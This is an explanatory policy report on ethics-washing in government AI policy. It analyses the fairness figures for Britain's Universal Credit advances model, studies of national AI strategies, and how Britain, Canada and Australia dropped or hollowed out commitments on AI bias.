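# Ethics-washing in government AI policy: how fairness and inclusion commitments fade as industry lobbies for adoption

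## What ethics-washing is and what governments promised on fairness

Ethics-washing is the use of ethical language to gain trust or avoid binding rules without accepting matching limits on conduct. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", and Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, similarly describes it as feigned ethical concern that improves how others see a person or organisation. In AI policy, the charge usually concerns a statement of principle. A company or ministry announces that its AI will be fair, but nobody who works there has to do anything differently.

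Governments have published many such statements. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted principles that cover inclusive growth and human rights, and the G20 endorsed them. UNESCO added a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, according to Global Network Initiative's *MAP AI Literature Review*. The European Commission's expert group included fairness among seven requirements for trustworthy AI, according to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, lists further sets of principles from Dubai, Japan, Mexico and the US Department of Defense. Green argues that "fairness" stated this abstractly cannot guide a specific action, and that most such principles come without any means of enforcement.

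Several governments have since deleted, cut back or reworded their promises while turning to adoption policy, which mainly aims for wider and faster use of AI by firms and public bodies. Technology firms lobbied for this shift, but it is much harder to establish whether their lobbying changed the promises.

### From company principles to government strategies

In *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018), Ben Wagner, then at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, credited the term "ethics-washing" to Chris Marsden, who had used it at a conference in Cambridge that May. Wagner thought ethics had become the new name for industry self-regulation. He described a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved and blamed the British government for a scandal in which DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million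 people without a legal basis.

The term "ethics-washing" reached newspapers in 2019, when Google set up an outside board to advise it on AI and dissolved it little more than a week later. Wagner described ethics-washing in the Associated Press article *Real or artificial?* as a pretence of good conduct, in which ethics becomes "a tool to reach an end, like avoiding regulation". Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, disagreed in the same article. He thought the companies' efforts were "a positive step rather than a fig leaf", but added that the proof would lie in their implementation.

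Critics applied the term "ethics-washing" to governments from the start. Wagner's main example in 2018 was the European Commission, which had announced that it would draft AI ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asked why the Commission did not call for those rights to be implemented if it wanted them respected. People can go to court over a fundamental right but not over an ethical guideline that restates it, so the guideline risks turning an actual right into what Wagner called a "potential" one. He proposed six minimum criteria for distinguishing serious commitments from superficial ones.

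Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who sat on the Commission's expert group and thought industry dominated its guidelines, gave a narrower definition. His *AI at the service of society* (2019) defines ethics-washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. AlgorithmWatch argued in *No red lines* that the longer the debate lasts, the longer a company's business model goes undisturbed by law. Metzinger's definition depends on purpose, so a sincere debate that happens to hold up a bill would not count. It also fits governments a little awkwardly, because they write the laws themselves. A government would be ethics-washing in this sense if it convened a panel to avoid legislating.

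The legal scholar Elettra Bietti's *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) focused mainly on technology companies. In a longer version, published in the journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), she described ethics language as a façade that justifies deregulation or self-regulation, and she found the same thing in public institutions. But she also warned against "ethics bashing", the habit of treating ethics as the opposite of law or as a mere cover for politics. In her view, serious moral reasoning about AI leads to a demand for effective laws and outside checks. A critic who accepts this should object to the lack of constraints rather than to the use of moral language.

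By 2020, critics were making this complaint about whole national strategies. Stanford HAI's *Governments Aren't Yet Serious About AI's Risk to Human Rights* (2020) reported on an analysis that found most governments paid lip service to civil liberties. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) applies the term "ethics-washing" to states that adopt similar ethical language without equivalent substantive commitments.

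### An everyday case: screening requests for benefits

People in Britain who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs these requests through a model. In its public record of the *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the DWP describes it as a supervised machine learning classifier, meaning a program that has learned from labelled past cases to sort new ones. A member of staff approves or declines the requests that the model scores as high risk, without knowing that the model picked them.

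The department has clear reasons to adopt the model. It reports that the model finds fraud about three times as effectively as random selection. But the direct savings are small. DWP told Parliament in December 2025 that they were less than £5.0 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected, though it credited its controls as a whole with preventing much more fraud. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the department is now testing another model to choose which existing claims staff should review.

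A *fairness commitment* is a government's promise to prevent or correct unjustified disadvantage that AI systems cause to groups of people. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), checks for such disadvantage by comparing how often the model flags each group's requests and how often those flags are correct, meaning that a member of staff then refused the advance. Each figure is the group's percentage divided by the comparison group's, so 1 means no difference.

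| Group | Comparison group | Rate of flags | Rate of correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |

Flags on foreigners are correct about as often as flags on British claimants (the gap between 0.97 and 1 is not statistically significant), so the higher number of flags on foreigners may reflect a real difference in fraud. Equal accuracy would still leave foreigners with a greater burden, because they get 2.27 times as many flags and would therefore get about 2.27 times as many mistaken ones. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is harder to defend, because the model flags them more often even though those flags are less likely to be correct.

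Whether the model counts as fair to couples depends heavily on who chooses the test. DWP treats a result as good when both ratios are on the same side of 1. Couples passed under that rule, although flags on couples are correct only about a quarter as often as flags on single people. DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination", kept the model running and promised to retrain it.

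A model can produce a gap between nationalities without using nationality as an input, if another input, such as a short address history, correlates with being foreign. The UK's Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens living there, reported that the department had privately shown it data that assured it nationality is not a risk factor (IMA, 2026). That assurance does not rule out a gap caused by other inputs.

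An *inclusion commitment* is a promise to let affected or disadvantaged groups share in AI's benefits or in decisions about it. Here, the department might promise to consult claimants' groups before it starts using a new model. It could keep that promise and still use an unfair model, or it could use a fair model that no claimant had any say in.

*Lobbying* means organised attempts to influence public decisions through meetings, submissions, funded research or campaigns. A software supplier that pressed ministers to drop the fairness tests would be lobbying. Amnesty International was also lobbying when it sent a parliamentary committee evidence against the system. Evidence that somebody lobbied does not by itself show anything improper.

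### What can happen to a promise

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) shows that a government can keep a commitment on fairness. Its first fairness analysis, from February 2024, became public only because the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained it under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that it showed disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then criticised the department, which promised to publish its analysis of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*. The department published one in July 2025. A named body was responsible for the promise, and anyone could check the result.

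A government that keeps a fairness promise once may not keep it again. In October 2026 an MP asked for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic, the legal term for traits such as age, race and disability. The minister gave no rates, replying in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That could be true even if a model sends requests to staff for checking.

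A government can also leave a commitment *empty*, so that it stays in the text but constrains nobody. The 2025 assessment covered only age, one of the nine protected characteristics in British equality law, because too few of the people the model flagged had answered the department's optional equality questions. The department wants a response rate of at least 70 per cent. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes evidence in which Amnesty argued that the department may have built systems "untestable for discrimination". The legal duty to treat races equally remains in force, but no published figure would reveal whether this model breaches it.

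Readers often cannot tell from a policy's text alone whether a commitment is kept or empty. In December 2025, the British government renewed its data and AI ethics framework, which still includes fairness, and added a self-assessment tool (Data in government, *Building trust in data and AI*, 2025). Whether the fairness commitment constrains anyone depends on what happens to a team that gives itself a low score.

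*Redefinition* keeps a word but changes what it requires. US officials still require "unbiased" AI from federal suppliers, but by bias they increasingly mean political slant. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, points out that a December 2025 White House memo on neutral AI lets vendors evaluate themselves. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and three other groups asked the government's purchasing agency to remove its "unbiased AI principles" from draft contract terms, and EPIC (2026) calls the principles ill-defined. Political scientists call this process "conversion", and they use "drift" for cases where an unchanged rule slowly loses its effect.

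*Deletion* is the easiest to observe. The US Commerce Department removed mentions of AI fairness, safety and "responsible AI" from an appeal for research collaborators, the Associated Press reported in *Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias* (2025).

### Why deletion is a puzzle

Ethics-washing requires ethical language. A government can do it by making empty commitments, or by keeping a word such as "fairness" but redefining it, so that a new purpose benefits from the word's good reputation. Deleting the word from a policy cannot itself be ethics-washing. If the government was only pretending to be committed to fairness, the deletion makes it more candid in that respect.

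A similar difficulty arises with companies. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, describe ethics-washing as treating ethics as a reputational asset instead of a binding constraint. But when they searched 424 articles on OpenAI's website, they found "ethics" or a related word in only 16, while "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. OpenAI uses the word "ethics" too rarely to be relying on it for its reputation, though it may be using "safety" that way.

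One hypothesis is that ethics-washing in one decade makes it easier for governments to delete fairness promises in the next, because those promises were never binding. Nobody has the job of enforcing them, deleting them takes away nobody's right to sue, and an official can do it by editing a web page. Duties under Britain's Equality Act are harder to remove, because ministers would have to ask Parliament to repeal them, in public and against organised opposition.

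This conjecture still needs testing, and it has a weakness. If deleting a promise has no consequences for a government, neither does keeping it, so the conjecture can explain why a deletion met little resistance but not why anyone bothered to make it. The motive has to come from elsewhere, such as a new government's ideology, a finance ministry's search for savings, or industry. That someone bothered to delete the words is even some evidence that they mattered, at least as a symbol or as something critics could quote. If the conjecture is right, governments should delete voluntary principles far more readily than statutory duties, and should remove the duties only after a visible fight. If binding duties disappear just as quietly, the conjecture is wrong.

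### What a charge of lobbying influence must establish

To say that lobbying killed a fairness commitment is to make four claims at once, and different evidence bears on each.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A commitment existed | Policy texts, statutes, audits of practice | The words never bound anyone |
| Industry sought its removal | Consultation submissions, meeting registers, spending records, released letters | Firms asked for something else, or asked in private |
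| The government removed it | Successive versions of the same policy | The duty moved to another document |
| It would otherwise have stayed | Interviews with officials, experiments, comparison with places that saw less lobbying | Another cause would have had the same effect |

Critics often give too little attention to what industry requested. Lobbying for faster government purchasing of AI is not the same as asking for a fairness clause to be deleted, even if the clause later disappears in the rush. Timing also matters, because a request made after a decision cannot have caused it.

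Most of the difficulty lies in the last row. Researchers can compare what firms asked for with what governments adopted and calculate "preference attainment", the share of an actor's requests that the final policy satisfies. A high score is consistent with influence, but equally consistent with officials who already agreed or lobbyists who asked for what they knew was coming. Other causes could also explain the policies. The Associated Press describes the American turn against "woke AI" as a project of the White House and the Republican-led Congress that threatens technology companies' own work on bias. In Britain, ministers have promised £14.6 billion in savings from fraud, error and debt by 2030–31, which gives them enough reason to want screening models even without lobbying from suppliers.

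Heymans and Heyman (2024), in *Identifying stakeholder motivations in normative AI governance*, reviewed research on the interests behind AI guidelines and argued that there is no robust method for substantiating claims of political motive beyond the guidelines themselves. A document whose vagueness suits industry does not prove that industry wanted it vague, because vagueness can also come from haste, compromise among many authors, or honest uncertainty about a new technology. Heymans and Heyman distinguish the interests that actors declare, which a researcher can find in submissions and speeches, from hidden agendas, which require interviews or internal papers to uncover.

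Despite the objection, a policy text and an audit can together establish that a promise constrains nobody, whatever the intent behind it. Calling the promise ethics-washing adds the claim that somebody made it, or left it in place, to win trust or hold off binding rules. That claim needs evidence from outside the text.

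## What national AI strategies say about ethics, rights and inclusion

A national AI strategy is a government's plan for AI, usually covering research funding, skills, public services and ethics. Canada published the first in 2017. By the end of 2025, 95 countries had one and another 30 were writing theirs, according to Faveri and Bhasin, who compared the contents of 74 strategies. Because so many governments write them, strategies are a natural place to look for promises about fairness. But a strategy is not normally a law, so governments can usually make these promises without being legally bound to keep them.

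### How Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 strategies

Faveri and Bhasin searched for the AI strategies of 205 countries. They accepted a document under any title if it dealt only with AI and applied to the whole country. This excluded digital strategies with a chapter on AI, plans for a single sector, and Canada's plan for AI in its federal public service. They also left out strategies they could not obtain or that were not in English. They report 11 non-English exclusions, but their appendix lists 20 countries' strategies as being in another language. Where a government had updated its strategy, they kept both versions, so the 74 are documents rather than countries. They added three regional strategies, from the EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries.

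They then read everything twice. On the first reading, they built a codebook, a list of recurring themes sorted into goals (what a government wants), approaches (how it plans to achieve them) and principles (the values it will respect). On the second, they copied the passages that matched each theme into a spreadsheet and recorded a 1 if the theme was present in a strategy and a 0 if it was absent. Finally, they charted the totals by year of publication to see whether strategies were becoming more alike.

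| Theme | Type | Strategies out of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | Approach | 71 |
| Ethical AI use | Principle | 68 |
| Building national capacity | Goal | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | Goal | 59 |
| Human rights and freedoms | Goal | 23 |
| Human diversity and inclusion | Principle | Fewer than 35 |
| Human dignity | Principle | Fewer than 35 |
| Public consultation | Approach | Fewer than 30 |
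| Legislation and regulation | Approach | Fewer than 30 |

Nearly every national AI strategy promises ethical AI, but fewer than half include diversity and inclusion among their principles. Faveri and Bhasin conclude that the commitment to ethics is broad but "substantively shallow" in a large proportion of strategies. They compare this to earlier findings on natural resource policy in Europe, where governments agreed on lofty goals but pursued them by completely different means. They warn that this kind of ethics-washing may reduce public trust in governments and cause conflict once governments have to put their strategies into practice.

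The data don't fully support the warning. A strategy that scores for ethics but not for inclusion covers fewer values, but its commitment to the values it does cover may still be strong. A government could bind itself to strict privacy rules without ever mentioning diversity. The codes also don't measure motive, and governments can borrow ethical language for innocent reasons. African strategies closely follow the African Union's, for example, and Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with little AI expertise of their own use it as a template.

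The pattern is more mixed in the EU. The European Commission prioritizes diversity and inclusion, while most member states do not. However, member states mention human rights as a goal more often than the Commission does. France's strategy stands out because it calls for assessments of discriminatory impact.

### What a 1 in the spreadsheet means

The codebook has no entry for fairness, bias or discrimination, so the study cannot show how many governments have committed to fairness. "Diversity and inclusion" is only a rough proxy.

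"Ethical AI use" covers ten narrower themes, including privacy, reliability and explainability, so a government that promised only reliable software would apparently count towards the 68. The figure of 23 for human rights is too narrow, because it counts only strategies that make rights a goal. The codebook also lists human rights as a principle, but the paper gives no total for that. This probably explains why Global Digital Policy Incubator's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights*, co-produced with Stanford in 2020, found that a majority of strategies mentioned human rights. Very few of them examined in any depth how AI would affect those rights.

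The larger problem is that a 1 records a mention and not its strength. Take two versions of an invented government's strategy:

| | 2021 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Before a public body uses AI to decide on benefits, it must test whether the system is fair to different groups and publish the result. The data regulator can suspend a system that fails." | "We will build fair AI. Fairness is central to our plan for adoption, and fair access to AI tools will help every worker. Public bodies should consider fairness when they buy AI." |
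| Uses of "fair" or "fairness" | 1 | 4 |
| Code for fairness | 1 | 1 |
| Duty to test and publish | Yes | No |
| Power to suspend the system | Yes | No |

The government has removed the duty and the regulator's power, and in one place "fair" now means access to software. A word count would instead show fairness becoming four times as prominent, and recording only whether fairness is mentioned would show no change.

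The count can also understate protection. If a government moves its fairness test from its strategy into a statute, the count falls even though the protection gets stronger. This could explain some of the gap between the Commission and EU member states, since the EU's AI Act already places strict duties on systems that decide who gets welfare. But it can only apply to strategies written when governments already expected the act, and many European strategies date from around 2019.

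Some researchers record more than whether a strategy mentions an issue. The Global Index on Responsible AI, which a South African think tank compiles with one local expert in each of 135 countries, now records separately whether a country has a policy and whether it carries that policy out. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports that 55 countries have a policy on gender and AI, but only 24 of those, fewer than half, show evidence of implementation. UN News' *AI getting women wrong* (2026) gives lower figures, apparently from older data. It reports that 24 of 138 countries refer to gender in their AI strategies, and 18 of those include substantive measures.

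*Who Can Change Course?*, a 2026 review of research on AI sovereignty, accepts that ethical language can influence practice but argues that including it in a strategy does not on its own show that affected people can influence decisions. According to the Global Center on AI Governance, 36 of 135 countries have a working mechanism for civil society organisations to take part in governing AI.

### What "inclusion" means in Indian policy

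Even a strong promise of inclusion can mean several things. In *Artificial Intelligence Governance as Policy Discourse*, Sumit, Buragohain and Singh (2026) used text-analysis software to study how the Indian government writes about AI. They collected 260 official documents, kept about 40 after screening, and chose seven for analysis: the 2018 national strategy, two papers on responsible AI from 2021, three reports from 2025 on growth, jobs and informal workers, and a ministry committee's report on security and ethics. They divided the seven into 37 sections. The software grouped passages with similar meaning and scored each section for language about risk and opportunity, and for how confident or cautious it sounded.

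The documents discuss innovation and growth mainly in their sections on strategy and governance, and risk mostly in those on regulation and protection. Ethics appears in many places but with less emphasis. The documents mention informal workers more than any other group, but mostly as people who will become more productive or receive better services, and seldom as people with rights to protect. Sumit and colleagues interpret inclusion in these texts as participation in the economy. That meaning covers a promise to retrain a worker but not a right to challenge the algorithm that assigns the worker's shifts.

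This distinction may apply well beyond India. For instance, Jamaica's 2024 strategy, which Faveri and Bhasin cite as an example of capacity-building, presents digital literacy as the way to spread AI's benefits.

The Indian study's numbers are fragile, however. One of its seven documents is a report about informal workers, which helps to explain why they top the list. The software settings also required at least ten texts for each topic. Since 37 sections can fill at most three topics of that size, it is unclear how the software produced the six or more topics that the paper describes. The study also cannot show that inclusion used to mean something else, because the researchers picked each document to represent a different side of Indian policy. The apparent shift from responsible AI in 2021 to growth in 2025 may simply reflect that selection.

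*India's AI Policy Landscape* reaches a similar conclusion on firmer evidence, because it compares the strategies with the statutes instead of only counting words in the strategies. It finds "rights-affirming vocabulary" in the strategies, but the law specifies the state's discretion more robustly than it specifies safeguards.

Counting also reveals little about why officials choose ethical language. Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026), in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, read 22 European strategies, interviewed three people and spent six months observing three committees drafting strategies. They argue that focusing on key terms misses how these documents persuade. The texts attach society's values to AI, tie it to national identity, and then contrast fear with hope to make action feel urgent. The observations and interviews suggest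 that drafters did this deliberately, with both policymakers and the wider public in mind.

This is closer to evidence of purpose than any of the counts, but it does not show ethics-washing, because officials may use stirring language for a commitment they intend to keep. Bucher and colleagues also did not measure whether the language affected what readers felt or did.

### Absence is not disappearance

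A strategy gets a 0 for inclusion whether the government deleted the topic or never mentioned it. Low totals for inclusion and human rights therefore cannot show that governments have dropped these commitments, because many may never have made them.

The strategies' dates make a recent change even harder to detect. Of the 74 strategies that Faveri and Bhasin coded, 18 date from 2019 and only five from 2025. Ethical use appears in 68 of the 74, so all five strategies from 2025 could omit it and the total would still look like a near-consensus. The paper's yearly charts would show a break that complete, and the paper reports none, but nobody could tell a smaller decline from chance. Faveri and Bhasin decided against yearly percentages for this reason. With five documents in a year, one document changes the percentage by 20 points.

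The set of countries with national AI strategies also changes from year to year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that strategies are spreading fastest among countries that had no formal AI policy five years ago. If fewer new strategies mention inclusion, that may be because the newcomers never promised it, while an increase may mask deletions by governments that started earlier.

The limited worldwide evidence on policy texts suggests that commitments are increasing. The first edition of the Global Center on AI Governance's assessment (2024) found 24 countries with government policies on gender and AI, and the second found 55. Between the editions, the average number of responsible-AI topics that a country's policies covered rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in the Global South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the Global North. The second edition's data end in September 2025, so they would show only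 the start of any later retreat, and 164 of the 215 recent policies it examined are non-binding. Still, these figures are evidence against the claim that fairness and inclusion are fading from government AI policy everywhere. The claim is more plausible for particular governments, or for the strength of commitments rather than their number.

Ulnicane (2022), in *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?*, found that AI policy documents already combined economic competitiveness with social aims, without addressing whether the two were compatible. Governments that now favour adoption are often settling a conflict that their earlier documents left open.

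### Softer regulation in three jurisdictions

Mark and Morison (2025) ask in *Governing AI Decision-Making* whether policy has changed direction. For this qualitative study, they selected prominent policy documents and government statements from the United States, the EU and China, dating from 2020 to early 2025 with a few later additions, and examined what problem each government took automated decision-making to pose. American policy treated the problem as a lack of innovation, European policy as a lack of trust, and Chinese policy as a threat to stability. Despite these differences, they found "regulatory softening" in all three after 2024, with governments increasingly putting innovation ahead of safeguards.

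The case is strongest for the United States, where the Trump administration revoked its predecessor's main executive order on AI. In the EU, Mark and Morison point to officials' talk of cutting red tape and to the Commission's withdrawal of its proposed AI Liability Directive, days after the announcement of a €200 billion AI investment fund. The AI Act had become law only the year before. The Chinese evidence does not fit the dates well. Their best example, a set of rules on generative AI that regulators softened after industry objected, is from 2023. In 2025 China added a duty to label AI-generated content.

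Mark and Morison read the texts closely instead of coding them, which let them see that a rule had become weaker while its subject stayed the same. But they chose the texts themselves, and someone looking for counter-examples might have chosen others. Softer regulation also doesn't always mean weaker fairness commitments, since a government can cut companies' reporting duties without changing its tests for discrimination.

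Mark and Morison say only that the softening is "likely" due to some mix of optimism about the technology, economic competition, national security and ambitions for global leadership. They do not list lobbying as a cause, although their Chinese example includes objections from industry.

Faveri and Bhasin kept both original and updated strategies and recorded the wording behind every code, so their data could help show whether a government dropped a commitment. But they added up the codes across countries and did not report what each government changed between versions.

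## How policy documents changed in Britain, Canada and Australia

Comparing a government's earlier and later policy documents shows whether a promise disappeared and what replaced it. Britain, Canada and Australia suit this comparison because each government addressed bias or fairness in a formal document between 2022 and 2024, then turned towards faster AI adoption in 2025.

| Country | Earlier commitment | Later position | Change |
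|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Test advanced AI models for bias (2023) | The testing body "will not focus on bias" (2025) | Deleted |
| Britain | Fairness as a principle for regulators (2023) | Still no legal duty to apply it | Empty |
| Canada | Duty on firms to reduce biased output (2022 bill) | Bill lapsed (2025) | Deleted before it took effect |
| Australia | Mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI (2024 proposal) | Reliance on existing law (2025) | Deleted before it took effect |
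| All three | Inclusion of disadvantaged groups | Mostly a share in AI's economic benefits | Partly redefined |

None of the three governments repealed a law against discrimination, and most of what they gave up had never been law.

### Britain takes bias out of the AI Safety Institute's remit

In November 2023, at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park, the British government launched an AI Safety Institute to test the most advanced AI models. In its announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government promised to explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI.

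The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave details the same month in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which names four areas for early tests: misuse such as cyberattacks and weapons development, societal impacts, the security of the systems themselves, and loss of control. Under societal impacts, DSIT listed "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination". It expected the institute to do some of this testing after a model's release, using incident reports and data on how people used the model. It also suggested that the institute might develop techniques for finding bias in training data.

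This fairness commitment was clear about its subject but weak. DSIT wrote only that early tests would "likely" cover the four areas. The institute was not a regulator, took no responsibility for release decisions and depended on companies for access to their models. If it had found that a model gave lower ratings to job applicants with African names, it could have told ministers and the company, but it could not have made the company fix it.

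On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected the previous July, renamed the AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said in one sentence that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, and in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025).

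| Date | Document | Position on bias |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2023 | Launch announcement | One of the harms the institute will explore |
| 14 February 2025 | Renaming announcement | The institute "will not focus on bias" |
| 14 February 2025 | Kyle, in the same announcement | The institute's work "won't change" |
| 24 February 2025 | Kyle's letter to Onwurah | The department deals with bias through other programmes |
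| 24 February 2025 | Kyle's statement to Parliament | The new name reflects what the team has "always focussed on" |

These accounts conflict, because if the institute was responsible for bias in 2023 but not in 2025, its work changed, at least on paper. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, backed Kyle's version and said the focus had been on security from the start. The 2023 plan partly supports him, since three of its four areas concern misuse, security and control. But *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported that the institute had invited grant applications on societal risks, including the danger of AI reinforcing biases in transport or emergency services. Bias may have been a small part of the institute's work, but the institute did more than mention it in a launch document.

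The government singled out bias for deletion and kept neighbouring social questions. The AI Security Institute has since listed among its risk areas "societal resilience", "human influence" (AI that manipulates or deceives people) and autonomous systems that escape oversight. Meyer's claim at the time that the institute was no longer watching societal risks and no longer seemed focused on AI running out of control turned out to be too broad.

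The government ruled out work on freedom of speech, although this was not one of the four areas DSIT had set in 2023. Kyle told Parliament that the team's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which makes a test for bias sound like a ruling on people's opinions. In practice, such a test can be a statistical comparison of error rates, like the one Britain's welfare department runs on its fraud model. By pairing bias with free speech, Kyle moved the term closer to meaning political slant, though he did not go as far as American officials, who have redefined it that way.

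### Where the work on bias was supposed to go

Kyle told Onwurah that his department was dealing with bias through "initiatives like the Fairness Innovation Challenge" and its work on AI assurance, meaning techniques for checking that AI systems perform as they should. He also said the change matched what the public expected of such an institute, but he cited no poll or consultation.

The Fairness Innovation Challenge could not simply have taken over the institute's task, because it was older than the institute. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government unit, was already asking for suitable cases in June 2023 (CDEI, *Fairness Innovation Challenge*, 2023). The challenge was a grant competition that provided a little over £465,000 in total for new ways to address bias and discrimination, with support from the privacy and equality regulators (DSIT, *The Fairness Innovation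 Challenge*, 2025). DSIT published the findings in December 2025. That month Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that the government "ran" the challenge (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). By then, ten months after Kyle's letter, the main programme he had named had finished.

The sums were also very different. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the institute in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), roughly 250 times the challenge's whole budget. Testing frontier models costs far more than helping a few organisations to study their own systems, so the ratio exaggerates the difference in priority. Still, the challenge's £465,000 could not have paid for the tests that DSIT described in 2023.

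In a useful finding from the challenge, DSIT reported that organisations need data on people's age, race and other characteristics to detect bias, but have practical difficulty getting it. The welfare department had the same difficulty when too few claimants answered its equality questions. So DSIT had new evidence that the problem was unsolved at about the time its dedicated programme ended.

AI assurance is a less convincing home for the work on bias. DSIT encourages companies to buy or develop such checks, but this does not oblige a model's developer to test for bias or to show anyone the results. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, objected on the day of the renaming that the government had previously promised to tackle these harms through the institute. He told The Independent, in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on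 bias in AI*, that it was unclear whether any plan to address them remained. Kyle partly answered him in his letter, but did not name anyone who would test the most advanced models for bias.

### The agreement with Anthropic

The press release announcing the institute's new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude. The government therefore took bias off its testing list on the same day that it announced closer ties with a company whose models it tests. The two sides would share insights on how AI could improve public services and help scientific research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he looked forward to exploring how Claude could help government agencies, and the government promised to seek similar agreements with other leading AI companies.

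The government has a conflict of interest. The institute can examine unreleased models only if companies cooperate, and Kyle described its work as "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with them. A government that needs this access, and hopes the same companies will help modernise its services, has reasons to avoid tests that might embarrass them, and could do so without any company asking.

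But the shared date is poor evidence that the agreement caused the change. Kyle was speaking at a security conference in Munich, and a press office has good reason to combine a minister's AI news into one release for such an occasion. If anything, Anthropic's earlier public statements count against a causal link. In 2023, when the institute's remit explicitly included bias, the UK government quoted Amodei welcoming the institute as a way to promote "independent evaluations across the spectrum of risks". Amodei may have changed his mind or taken a different position in private, but a register of ministers' meetings would seldom reveal that. Every developer also benefits when the government stops testing for bias, so a bargain with one of them is not an obvious explanation.

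Politics in Washington may explain more. Meyer saw the revised remit as part of a British effort to align with the new Trump administration. In the same week, Britain and the United States refused to sign a declaration at an AI summit in Paris that called for inclusive AI. American officials objected to excessive regulation, while many observers thought the language on inclusion was the real obstacle. The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with harder questions about national security, The Independent reported.

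Unlike the Anthropic agreement, alignment with Washington would explain why the government mentioned freedom of speech, a favourite theme of that administration, in a sentence about a technical testing body. It would also explain why a Labour government with no evident quarrel with equality law dropped a task that a Conservative one had assigned. But this too is an inference from timing and wording, and no official has confirmed it. When Onwurah asked a year later why the name had changed, Narayan stressed that he was passing on "second-hand information". In *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), a transcript of evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, he attributed the change to AI's growing importance for national security and thought the new name might also have helped to attract certain kinds of staff, but neither point required the government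 to exclude bias.

### The British fairness principle and the law beneath it

Britain's other promise came in a white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. As CDEI explained, it proposed fairness, which included avoiding bias, as one of five principles for regulating AI across sectors. The government asked existing regulators, such as those for privacy and financial services, to apply the principles in their fields. It gave the principles no legal force, though it expected to require regulators to have regard to them later.

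The government never introduced that duty, so the fairness principle is an empty commitment. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek to legislate on the most powerful AI models, but more than two years later it had not introduced a bill (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). Even that bill might not have covered fairness, because the government had promised it for a small number of developers.

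Ministers reply that the principle does not need to constrain anyone because the law already does. Narayan told Parliament that data protection law, equality law and sector-specific rules apply to AI systems, and that people can seek redress when a system breaks them. He told the human rights committee that a firm's liability is the same whether it uses AI or an older statistical method. He is right about the basic prohibition. An employer that rejects women because a program ranks them lower cannot defend itself by blaming the program.

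According to the transcript from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked whether any organisation must meet mandatory conditions, such as an impact assessment, before it deploys AI. Narayan had no single answer across the different sets of rules. When asked which regulators could block a system in advance, he mentioned conditions on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and said that most other regulation works by checking compliance afterwards. Onwurah asked whether the government had finished the analysis of gaps in AI regulation that a parliamentary committee first requested in 2023. Narayan said he had not seen "a single look" at the gaps, although he pointed to one, on chatbots and online safety, that the government had found and closed. He also could not say what powers the government's digital service has to enforce ethical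 standards on departments.

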